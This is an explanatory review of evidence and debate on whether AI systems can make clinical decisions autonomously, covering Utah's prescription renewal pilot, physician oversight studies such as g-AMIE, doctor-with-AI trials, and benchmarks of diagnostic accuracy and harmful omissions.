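Supporters of autonomy have mostly started with repeat prescriptions. In January 2026 the state of Utah announced that it would let an AI system from the company Doctronic legally take part in decisions to renew medicines for chronic conditions. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called this the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven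 Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot responds to clinician shortages and cost, and physicians review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients.

A renewal is a much smaller decision than the ones in the Mount Sinai test, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. It still carries risk, since the patient's kidneys may have worsened or another doctor may have added a drug that interacts with the first. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to see the patient's existing health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the information the AI has with what people renewing prescriptions in the United States routinely have, rather than with an ideal. That is a fair way to measure whether patients lose anything, but the AI could meet this standard and still repeat the mistakes of a hurried clinic.

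*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, from Fierce Healthcare, reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months. Physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, so they disagreed with a renewal in about 6 or 7 of every 100 cases overall. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and the agreement rate doesn't show who was right when they and the AI differed. Doctors were still checking the decisions, so these results don't yet show what happens when the AI acts alone.

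*Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a nationwide survey of 2,708 physicians, asked where AI should first be used to prescribe. The most common answer, chosen by 73.7%, was decisions with standard treatment guidelines, and 55.2% chose decisions about whether to extend a current therapy. Only 1.7% answered "none". But 65.8% said they valued their own autonomy above an AI model's effectiveness, so most respondents presumably had in mind a system that leaves the final decision to a doctor.

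Vinod Khosla wants to go further. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, he and a co-author call for experiments with models of care that put AI in control, while disclosing an investment in a company where doctors supervise the AI. The JAMA authors predict that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", as quoted in Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Prescription renewals might almost be enough to satisfy "some", but "many" would have to include decisions about patients whose diagnosis is not yet settled.

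"Ready" also refers to what the AI can do, and hospitals may still be unable to use it by then. Emanuel told Southwick that regulators, courts and insurers have yet to settle who approves such systems, who is liable for their mistakes and who pays. Axios has covered a slower forecast, in which people stay involved in decisions for five years while automated systems take over refills and routine test results. Under that forecast, systems that make clinical decisions alone would win approval within a decade, but only for well-defined, lower-risk situations.

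### The reply that the patients weren't real

Nearly all the evidence in the JAMA article comes from written cases and simulated patients, which is why the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that the claim of superiority "remains unproven". Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, adds that doing better at a measurable task doesn't always make patients healthier. In a recent randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, AI advice improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

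Emanuel and Baker-Butler dispute an Oxford study by Bean that critics such as Wachter have cited. In it, a model did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a case to it than when it received the written case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that these people were passing on somebody else's symptoms, so "the worst headache of their life" could become a "bad headache". They say a person in real pain would have described it correctly. They may well be right, but the patient actors who talked to AMIE didn't have the symptoms they described either. If this problem makes the Oxford result unreliable, it also weakens the AMIE results, though perhaps less, because AMIE asked follow-up questions.

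The authors accept that only a few of the studies were done in real clinical situations. Emanuel blames the lack of rules on liability and payment, which discourages the trials that could justify writing those rules. The trials would also have to measure doctors' diagnostic accuracy. In the reply to Wachter, Emanuel and Baker-Butler say physicians make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, but Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose.

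## The case for a physician in charge, and whether physician review helps

Doctors' professional bodies in the United States want the opposite of what Emanuel and colleagues propose. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies under which AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", with physicians overseeing it in all patient care. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) that March proposed model laws to stop AI from replacing a physician in prescribing or managing care, and to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from helping AI "providers" get independent licences.

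The American College of Physicians (ACP) represents specialists in internal medicine, the general medical care of adults. It recommended in 2024 that AI should not replace physicians' decisions (ACP, 2024), and it kept to that view in an ethics paper published in the same month as the JAMA article (ACP, 2026). One of the paper's four positions, as listed in RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026), is that AI should support a physician's independent judgement about what a particular patient needs and values. Both bodies represent physicians, whose work is at stake, so their position deserves as much scrutiny as the investors' enthusiasm.

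Robert Wachter is less absolute. In an interview for Tradeoffs' *We Can’t Afford All These Humans* (2026), he expected AI to take over the day-to-day management of cholesterol, diabetes and blood pressure, perhaps with a doctor on hand for complex patients. He also conceded that when somebody has already organised the facts, doctors "may sometimes get in the way if we try to intervene".

Some developers want a physician in charge too. Jakob Kather, an oncologist, led the team behind MIRA, an agent that handles emergency patients in a simulated hospital. In EKFZ for Digital Health's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records*, Kather compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot, which takes over routine tasks while the professional remains responsible. The comparison still allows some autonomy, since an autopilot constantly makes small adjustments without the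 pilot approving each one. "Under a physician's authority" could therefore mean that a doctor signs every order, or that a doctor monitors the agent and can take over.

### Why keep a physician in charge

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that a physician should be in charge because someone must be responsible for treatment decisions, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at making a diagnosis from written cases and health records, but argue that treatment is different because it often has no single correct answer. Trials and guidelines reflect the people researchers studied, while real patients often have several illnesses at once or want something other than what the trial measured. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is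 often good medicine", they write, and somebody has to answer for the deviation. They think a clinician who will be held responsible weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

Fear of blame can make doctors careful, but it can also lead them to order tests that protect themselves more than the patient. Accountability also doesn't require a physician, since the law could make a hospital or a software company liable for an agent's decisions. Wachter told Tradeoffs that at the moment nobody really knows how to bill, or whom to sue, when no doctor has signed the note. This is a strong practical reason to keep the doctor's signature for now, but legislators could remove that reason.

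The arrangement may also be unfair to the doctor. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter relays a question from Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello. If the AI was right the last 20 times, the physician learned to trust it, and it then goes badly wrong, is it fair that the physician is the one who gets sued? In *Clinician in the loop* (2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe.

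Another reason to keep a physician in charge is that a doctor can notice a patient's distress in the room. In *The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) recalls being a medical student and concluding that a woman with abdominal pain and constipation had irritable bowel syndrome. The supervising physician asked the same questions, saw that the woman was looking at the floor, and said she seemed worried. The woman's sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer. The physician and the woman talked for 15 minutes about her fears and her future screening.

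A chatbot might well have learned about the sister, since a thorough history includes the family's illnesses. According to the reply that Wachter published, expert physicians rated Google's AMIE favourably for taking a family history in 50% of simulated consultations, against 21% for the doctors it was compared with. A chatbot would have been less likely to notice where the patient was looking. The doctors in the case still thought irritable bowel syndrome was the most likely diagnosis, so the student and the supervisor would have scored the same on a test of diagnostic accuracy.

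Physical examination matters even when the only goal is a correct decision. New confusion was the reason for sending the 70-year-old with pneumonia to hospital, and a confused patient typing into a chat window can't reliably judge whether she is confused. Her daughter, or a family doctor who has seen her for years, would recognize it. This is a good reason to have a person at the bedside, though a nurse could report the confusion to an agent just as well as to a physician.

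### From approving each order to reviewing cases later

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how American medicine already supervises nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who can diagnose and treat many conditions. Some practise independently, answering to a licensing board. Others have a written agreement with a physician that defines what they can do and may include checks on their prescriptions or notes. Others work under direct supervision, where a physician delegates particular tasks and watches more closely.

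Companies and researchers have tried a similar range of clinician oversight with AI. At the health company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. At K Health, a chatbot takes the history and suggests diagnoses and treatments. Clinicians then review the transcript and deal with the patient themselves, and a physician must review every prescription before it goes out. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and refers only those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

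Physicians can also supervise after treatment. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in April recommended that hospital physicians meet regularly, perhaps weekly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations. These meetings come too late for a patient already harmed, but they could uncover a mistake the agent makes in one patient out of 50, which a doctor approving single orders might never recognise as a pattern.

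Checking every message offers the most protection but takes the most doctors' time. ASHABot's approach takes far less, but it depends on the system detecting which questions it can't answer, and a nurse-midwife would never review an answer that was confident but wrong. Vedadi and colleagues tried an intermediate approach, in which the AI talks to the patient without a doctor present, but a doctor must approve the diagnosis and plan before the patient receives either.

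### AMIE under later physician review

Google's researchers built g-AMIE, the new version of AMIE, from several agents that run on the company's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. One agent interviews the patient in three stages. It takes a general history, asks questions to distinguish between the most likely diagnoses, and then summarises the information it has gathered so that the patient can correct it. A second agent checks each reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it, and tries up to three times to remove any it finds. A third writes a standard medical note from the conversation and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reviews the note alongside the full transcript, makes any necessary edits, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

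Patient actors played 60 scenarios by text chat. Each actor performed the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a recently qualified primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All the human clinicians worked under AMIE's restriction on giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the results without knowing who or what had done the interview. They were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Another 19 physicians judged the notes before and after the reviewers' edits.

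| Measure | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Share of the scenario's recommended next steps in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
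| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

AMIE did best on almost everything, although the clinicians had not been trained to work this way. Doctors learn to connect their questions with a diagnosis as they go, but in this study they could not share the diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Every group scored poorly on management. Even AMIE's plans covered less than 40% of the steps the scenarios required, and guidelines matter most in choosing next steps.

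Comparing the notes before and after editing is more useful for judging oversight, because it doesn't depend on how well the human clinicians coped with the chat. The reviewers' edits to g-AMIE's notes improved the diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 scenarios, made it worse in 13, and made no difference in the rest. The edits brought no statistically significant improvement in the management plans either.

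This result may make physician review look worse than it is. The reviewers often shortened AMIE's long notes, for example by cutting the explanation of the diagnosis. The evaluators may have marked the notes down for cuts that would have changed nothing for the patient, and Vedadi and colleagues themselves doubt that the usual measures of a good note still work when AI writes the first draft. The reviewers also couldn't ask the patient a quick question. In interviews, they said the system gave them too little flexibility to contact patients or arrange more urgent care.

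The reviewing physicians did consistently correct false statements. AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as the clinicians' notes did. In one case AMIE missed pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked inflammation of the gallbladder too low. A reviewer could find such an error by comparing the note with the transcript, but could check a debatable diagnosis only against their own opinion.

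Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. Reviewers still found it hard work, probably partly because AMIE's notes were long. Rodman, who also worked on this study, argues in his commentary with Parsons that a clinician owns a decision only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision". A doctor with a queue of finished notes will be tempted to skip that reasoning to save more time.

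### Trials of doctors with and without a language model

Other researchers have tested doctors who can consult a model but make the decision themselves. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in Nature Medicine, lists eight recent comparisons of doctors and AI, only three of which also measured doctors working with the AI.

In 2024, Goh and colleagues had 50 physicians work through six written cases based on real patients, some with GPT-4 and some without. In 2025, they gave 92 physicians five cases about management, revealing the information in stages. McDuff and colleagues (2025) used a Google model with extra medical training and 302 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, whose cases are usually difficult. The last column below shows how far AI help moved doctors' scores from the unaided level toward the AI's own score.

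| Trial | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024, diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| McDuff 2025, correct diagnosis among the first ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Goh 2025, management reasoning | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

The doctors did better with the AI than without it in all three trials, though the two-point gain in the 2024 trial could easily be chance. They did not do better than the AI alone in any of the trials. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) contrasts such results with the long-standing expectation in medical computing that a person and a computer do best together.

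It isn't clear why the doctors gained so much more on management than on diagnosis. One possibility is that accepting a suggested diagnosis means giving up the one the doctor already has in mind, while advice on management often just adds something the doctor had forgotten, such as a follow-up test. Doctors may find it easier to accept a reminder than to admit a mistake. GPT-4 was also only eight points better than the doctors at management, so they had a smaller gap to close.

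These models are now old, and the gap has grown. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o1 scored 89% on management reasoning and physicians scored 34%. But that study and the other three from 2026 on the list all tested models alone, so none shows whether a doctor using o1 would score closer to 89% or 34%. This is a strange omission, because most doctors who use AI use it as an assistant. The Kenyan trial did test assisted clinicians, with real patients, but the advice didn't change how often treatment failed.

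### When the advice is wrong

In those trials the AI was usually right, and the doctors' main failing was not using it enough. But supervision is meant for cases where the AI is wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues deliberately created such cases in a trial in Lahore, which *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each then worked through six written cases and could consult an AI's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. One of these was for a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse through the day. Her blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited a nerve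 and muscle test that wasn't in the case.

Physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate advice. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, and all cases counted equally, the flawed advice lowered scores in those cases by about 23 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also can't show how much the training helped, because everyone took the course.

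An older American experiment did include an unaided baseline. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Bihorac reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Marking the areas of the chest X-ray that the AI had relied on did little to help, although such explanations are often proposed to keep doctors alert.

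Both experiments used far more errors than a good model makes. If an AI's bad advice lowered doctors' performance by 23 points in only one case out of 20, the average loss would be little more than one point, and the doctors could easily gain more than that from its good advice in the other 19. But physician review is supposed to protect the patient in that one case, and it may protect that patient much less than it seems to.

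Doctors may also go along with advice they think is wrong. Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the example of a specialist who examines a thyroid lump with ultrasound and judges it harmless, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the warning may lead to unnecessary treatment. Overruling it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and, if the AI turns out to be right, explaining why there was no biopsy. A doctor could therefore follow the AI without believing it, and better training in evaluating AI wouldn't change that.

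### Why a pair can do worse than its better half

Suppose an AI gives the right answer for 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor working alone does so for 75. Both are right for 70 patients, only the AI is right for 20, only the doctor is right for 5, and neither is right for 5. If the doctor sees the AI's answer before deciding, the result depends on the 25 patients for whom exactly one of them is right.

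A doctor who picks the right answer for half of those 25 makes 82 or 83 correct decisions, which is better than working alone but worse than the AI. Accepting every suggestion gives 90, the same as the AI alone. To do better than the AI, the doctor has to pick correctly for more than 20 of the 25. The most the pair could achieve is 95.

Improving on both the AI and the doctor is much easier when the two are equally accurate. If each is right about 80 patients, and both are right about 65, there are 30 patients for whom only one is right. The doctor needs to choose correctly for just 16 of these to do better than either alone. Consistent with this, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the meta-analysis that the JAMA article relies on, that combining people and AI tended to improve the result where people were better than the AI and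 worsen it where the AI was better. In the AMIE study, too, the reviewers improved the diagnosis about three times as often when a physician had done the interview as when g-AMIE had.

A physician can improve on even a very accurate AI by using information the AI lacks, such as that the patient is confused. If the physician reads only the summary the AI read, and the AI diagnoses more accurately, the physician's opinion will usually be the worse one. Most of the experiments gave the physician and the AI the same written case, so they tested the kind of review that is least likely to help.

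The two failures also need opposite remedies. Telling doctors to trust the AI more would probably have raised their scores in Goh's 2024 trial and lowered them in Lahore. Doctors need a way to tell the two situations apart, such as a transcript to check the AI's facts against.

### Whether doctors keep the skill to review

All of this assumes that the doctor's own ability stays the same. The best-known evidence that it may not is from Budzyń and colleagues (2025). *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres started using AI to point out adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards.

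A fall of six points within months is worrying, because a missed adenoma can become a cancer. But the researchers didn't randomly assign patients or doctors, so differences between the patients examined before and after could explain part of the fall. Spotting adenomas is also a visual skill that doctors practise many times a day. Diagnostic reasoning may fade more slowly, or in a way that is harder to measure.

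According to RheumNow, the ACP's position in its ethics paper is that loss of skill is an ethical problem as well as a training one, because it could harm patients and cost doctors the independence that the college wants to protect. Many doctors are already exposed to the risk. In the AMA's 2026 survey, reported in Healthcare News' *News & Notes*, 81% of physicians said they used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, although that figure includes uses such as paperwork that probably have little effect on a doctor's judgement.

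Hospitals could ask doctors to write down their own diagnosis for some patients before they see the AI's. This would keep the doctors in practice and give the hospital an independent opinion to compare with the AI's, but it would also use up some of the time that reviewing finished cases is meant to save.

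## The case that language models are not yet safe to decide

In July 2024, six months after the Mount Sinai group called language models "autonomous practitioners", a team based mainly in Munich came to nearly the opposite conclusion. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models diagnosed patients less accurately than doctors, often departed from guidelines and were not ready to make clinical decisions alone. The models tested are now obsolete, so the sceptical case depends on which of those faults newer models still have.

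### Abdominal pain in a Boston hospital

Hager and colleagues used the records of 2,400 people who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). The model began with the written history of the illness and had to request the physical examination, blood tests and scans before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. For each scan, it received the radiologist's description but not the conclusion, which often named the disease. The Mount Sinai agents could read these conclusions.

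All five models were versions of Meta's Llama 2, which had also performed poorly in the Mount Sinai test. Hager and colleagues couldn't test GPT-4 because the rules for using the patient data barred sending it to outside companies. Two of the five models had extra medical training but couldn't complete the task of requesting tests, so they only diagnosed patients from complete records.

Four hospital doctors from Germany and the United States also diagnosed 80 of the patients from complete records, with about 89% accuracy. The models scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower on the same records. On the full set of patients, the three models that could request tests were less accurate when they had to choose the tests than when they had complete records. The accuracy of the best of the three, OASST, fell from 67.8% to 54.9%.

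Some mistakes were very basic. Llama 2 Chat recognised low laboratory results as low only 26.5% of the time, even when given the normal range. OASST requested pancreatic enzyme tests, the standard blood tests for pancreatitis, for only 56.5% of the patients who had the disease. Even after a correct diagnosis, the models rarely recommended removing part of the bowel when diverticulitis had perforated it.

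The models' answers also depended on how Hager and colleagues presented a case. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by up to 18 points with the order of the same findings. Asking WizardLM for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered its accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6 points. Extra information could also lower accuracy. Llama 2 Chat scored 21.6 points higher on pancreatitis when given only the history and laboratory results. To get the most accurate diagnosis from such a model, a doctor would have to guess the disease first and then decide which information to provide.

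### Newer models on the same diseases

Researchers have since run newer models on Hager's patients. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, tested an agent called DxEvolve on the 80 patients the doctors had diagnosed. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, used 599 of the patients and a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. That model has 4 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), compared with 70 billion for the Llama 2 models.

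Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on patients from the same hospital database. Their set included 383 people with the four diseases Hager studied, though not necessarily the same people as in Hager's set. In every test below, the AI had to request patient information itself.

| Test | AI | Patients | Correct diagnoses |
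|---|---|---|---|
| Hager and colleagues | OASST, based on Llama 2 | 2,400 | 54.9% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 599 | 81.5% |
| Ren and colleagues | DxEvolve | 80 | 90.4% |
| Bao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 383 | 96% |

DxEvolve scored slightly above the doctors' 88.8%, but with 80 patients the gap is about one person. The doctors had the advantage of complete records, but DxEvolve could consult notes it had made on the other patients in Hager's set, all of whom had one of the same four diseases. Those notes raised its accuracy by about nine points on a larger sample and by about five points on patients from a Chinese hospital.

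Qiu and colleagues' software made the model request at least two tests before it could give a diagnosis. A simple rule like this can prevent some of the hasty diagnoses that Hager and colleagues had complained about.

The finding that models are far worse than doctors at diagnosing these four diseases is therefore out of date. But for other diseases, Claude Sonnet 5 was right for only 53.3% of 21 patients with pneumonia and 40% of seven with a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Some of those errors may be disagreements about labels, since an answer had to match the main diagnosis in the hospital's records. Bao and colleagues describe a patient who had internal bleeding after gallbladder surgery. Their agent named the bleeding, but the hospital had recorded the inflamed gallbladder that led to the operation.

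### The detail a patient leaves out

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues argue in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (July 2026) that current models are still unsafe. The paper is an opinion article with no cases, models or scoring of its own, so all its numbers come from other people's experiments. Eight of the 13 authors work at the company Atman Labs, and most of the others are hospital and university doctors. The authors declare no conflict of interest, but a company's views on what today's models lack may well be connected with what it hopes to build.

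They object to autonomous triage, in which an AI decides how urgently a person with a new problem needs care, with little or no involvement from a clinician. They don't object to tools that advise doctors. They imagine a 41-year-old woman who tells an app that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it was the worst pain of her life, or that it peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, and the app doesn't ask. The app suggests a tension headache or migraine and sends her for routine follow-up, when she may have a subarachnoid haemorrhage.

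Sivanathan and colleagues blame the way developers train models. A model learns to predict text and to give answers that people like, but neither teaches it that missing a haemorrhage is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. They conclude that more knowledge wouldn't solve the problem.

This may explain why a model fails to ask, but it doesn't show that every system built on a model must fail. A developer can add a fixed rule to ask about sudden onset whenever somebody reports a headache, or penalise missed emergencies more heavily in training. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which agents that conducted a systematic interview did better than ordinary chat. They regard such an interview as something added to the model, but where the question comes from makes no difference to the patient.

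They also object that the agents which have outscored physicians in simulated hospitals worked from histories that clinicians had already taken and tidied up. The tests on Hager's patients, including the recent ones with high scores, also used such histories.

### Severe errors behind a good average

Two models that are each right 95% of the time can differ in safety, because one may make mostly trivial mistakes while the other misses haemorrhages. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which an AI's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. The AI still gave actively harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians followed at least part of it in 59% of those. If the 99% and 7.8% figures cover the same encounters, most of the harmful advice came in answers that counted as following the guidelines. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

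Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues made the most detailed recent measurement of harmful advice in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), and have since added models from 2026. They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case they listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians rated every action on a nine-point scale, from 1 if taking it could cause severe harm to 9 if leaving it out could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed. Software then compared each model's written advice with the ratings.

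The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the AI. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. An omission is harder for a doctor to notice than a wrong prescription, because the rest of the advice may be sensible.

*IatroBench* (2026) also found that all six models it tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had higher average scores for harm by omission than for harm by what they recommended. GPT-5.2's omission average of 1.13 includes 18 empty answers out of 125, each scored as 4. Without them, its average would be about 0.65, the lowest of the six. An empty answer leaves a patient without help, but it is a different fault from incomplete advice.

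Wu and colleagues accept that their grading is strict about omissions. An action that the advice implies but doesn't state often counts as missing, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. General-purpose models did better when the prompt encouraged complete recommendations, so brevity probably accounted for some of the apparent danger.

People who think newer models have dealt with this problem can point to the 2.9%. They can also ask, as Wu and colleagues do, "compared with what?" Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AIs. In a randomised study of 101 American physicians on the same cases, those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but both groups scored below leading models working alone. The grading may have been unfair to the physicians, since busy people write less than models and leave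 more unstated. Still, the result makes it hard to reject an AI merely because it sometimes makes severe errors.

For very rare errors, the tests are too small to tell. If an AI makes a fatal mistake in one patient out of 10,000, a test of 100 cases will almost certainly miss it. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, researchers would need *n* independent cases without a single fatal mistake, where

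(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives *n* ≈ 30,000. Hager's set of 2,400 patients is less than a tenth of that. Nobody has shown that doctors meet such a standard either, but one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients, while a fault in a widely used model could affect patients in every hospital that runs it.

### Deciding without enough information

Sivanathan and colleagues' claim that models don't notice missing information relies heavily on an experiment in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026). Auger and Scott simulated 1,000 patients with headache or facial pain, spread evenly over 33 diagnoses. A scripted doctor could ask about 40 features of the illness, and the transcripts covered between eight and all 40 of them. GPT-5.2 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini read each transcript, listed possible diagnoses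 and made decisions about tests, drugs and urgency.

With full histories, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time. With only a fifth of the information, it should have become much more cautious:

| GPT-5.2's response | Full history | One-fifth of the history |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 |
| Said it was inappropriate to decide on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% |
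| Gave an emergency patient routine follow-up or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% |

GPT-5-mini was worse, sending 54.8% of emergency patients to routine follow-up or self-care when it had the least information. GPT-5.2 also made this mistake more often for women than for men (23.5% versus 7.3%), a difference its high diagnostic accuracy would have hidden.

The most alarming result is also the least certain. A lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from around the spine, can reveal bleeding that a scan has missed. When 40% or less of the history was available, both models always advised against the procedure for patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage who should have had it. But Auger and Scott's percentages imply that only 16 patients clearly needed the test and that GPT-5.2 advised against it for two of them, so "always" seems to mean at most two patients for that model.

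More generally, the transcripts were fixed, so the models couldn't ask questions. When deciding on tests, they could answer that it was inappropriate to decide, but they seldom did. When deciding on urgency, they had to choose between the emergency department, review within 48 hours, routine follow-up and self-care. A cautious doctor would have chosen one of the urgent options, so the models' choices were still bad. But no doctors took the test, and an agent that can ask questions might have obtained the missing details.

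The Oxford study that Emanuel and Baker-Butler dispute gives similar evidence. Models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of written scenarios but in fewer than 34.5% of conversations with members of the public. Sivanathan and colleagues add that models can accept false information. When researchers put an invented laboratory value, physical sign or disease into a prompt, models elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of cases. GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford study, is well behind current models, and developers may have reduced such failures since.

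The best reply to this objection comes from Bao and colleagues. Their agent, Decision2Care, gives a probability for every option at each step instead of writing out its reasoning. It also reports how confident it is in its diagnosis, and it refers the patient to a clinician if that confidence is below 0.70. Bao and colleagues ran it on 546 hospital patients with 12 diseases, then ran it again with evidence missing or falsified:

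| Evidence the agent received | Diagnoses it kept | Accuracy of those it kept | Accuracy over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 49.3% | 98.5% | 86.5% |
| History withheld | 35.1% | 97.5% | 59.4% |
| Decisive results replaced with normal ones | 4.2% | 84.3% | 22.2% |

The agent made far more mistakes when the evidence was poor, but it referred nearly all of them to a clinician, which is close to the behaviour that Sivanathan and colleagues say models lack. The percentages work out at about four or five confident mistakes among the 546 patients in each condition.

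Even so, half of the patients needed a clinician when the record was complete. The system was also cautious because the researchers had set a threshold to keep about half of the cases, so another system using the same model could be much less cautious. Everyone in the test was already in hospital with a serious illness. Most people who ask an app about a headache have nothing dangerous, and an app that referred half of them to a doctor might overwhelm the clinics it was meant to relieve.

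### Different answers for the same patient

The models Hager tested changed their answers when the wording or order of a case changed. Newer systems seem much steadier. When Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on 14 variants that reworded the questions, shuffled the options and reformatted the records, its accuracy never changed by more than about two points. But on NOHARM, Wu and colleagues found that every model did worse after changes that shouldn't have affected the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Physicians had approved ten such changes for each case. Tools that search medical sources before answering declined less than general-purpose models.

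A model can also give different answers to exactly the same text, because it usually picks each word fragment with some randomness. *ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol five times on the same questions about hospital records. The model's overall score hardly changed, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. Agreement between runs in the scores on individual questions was also high, at 0.87 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but some questions still received a better answer in one run than in another.

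A steady average can hide such changes, because a better answer for one patient in the second run can offset a worse answer for another. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy on cholecystitis ranged from 88.4% to 93.0% over Bao and colleagues' five runs, so at least six of the 129 patients must have been diagnosed correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. Doctors are inconsistent too, but a hospital probably expects software to give the same answer for identical patients.

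The usual remedy is to run the model several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Qiu and colleagues ran their small model five times on each of the 599 abdominal patients, and in the half where the runs agreed most, the diagnosis was right 99% of the time. At the prices Bao and colleagues give, five full work-ups with Claude Sonnet 5 cost only about 73 cents a patient.

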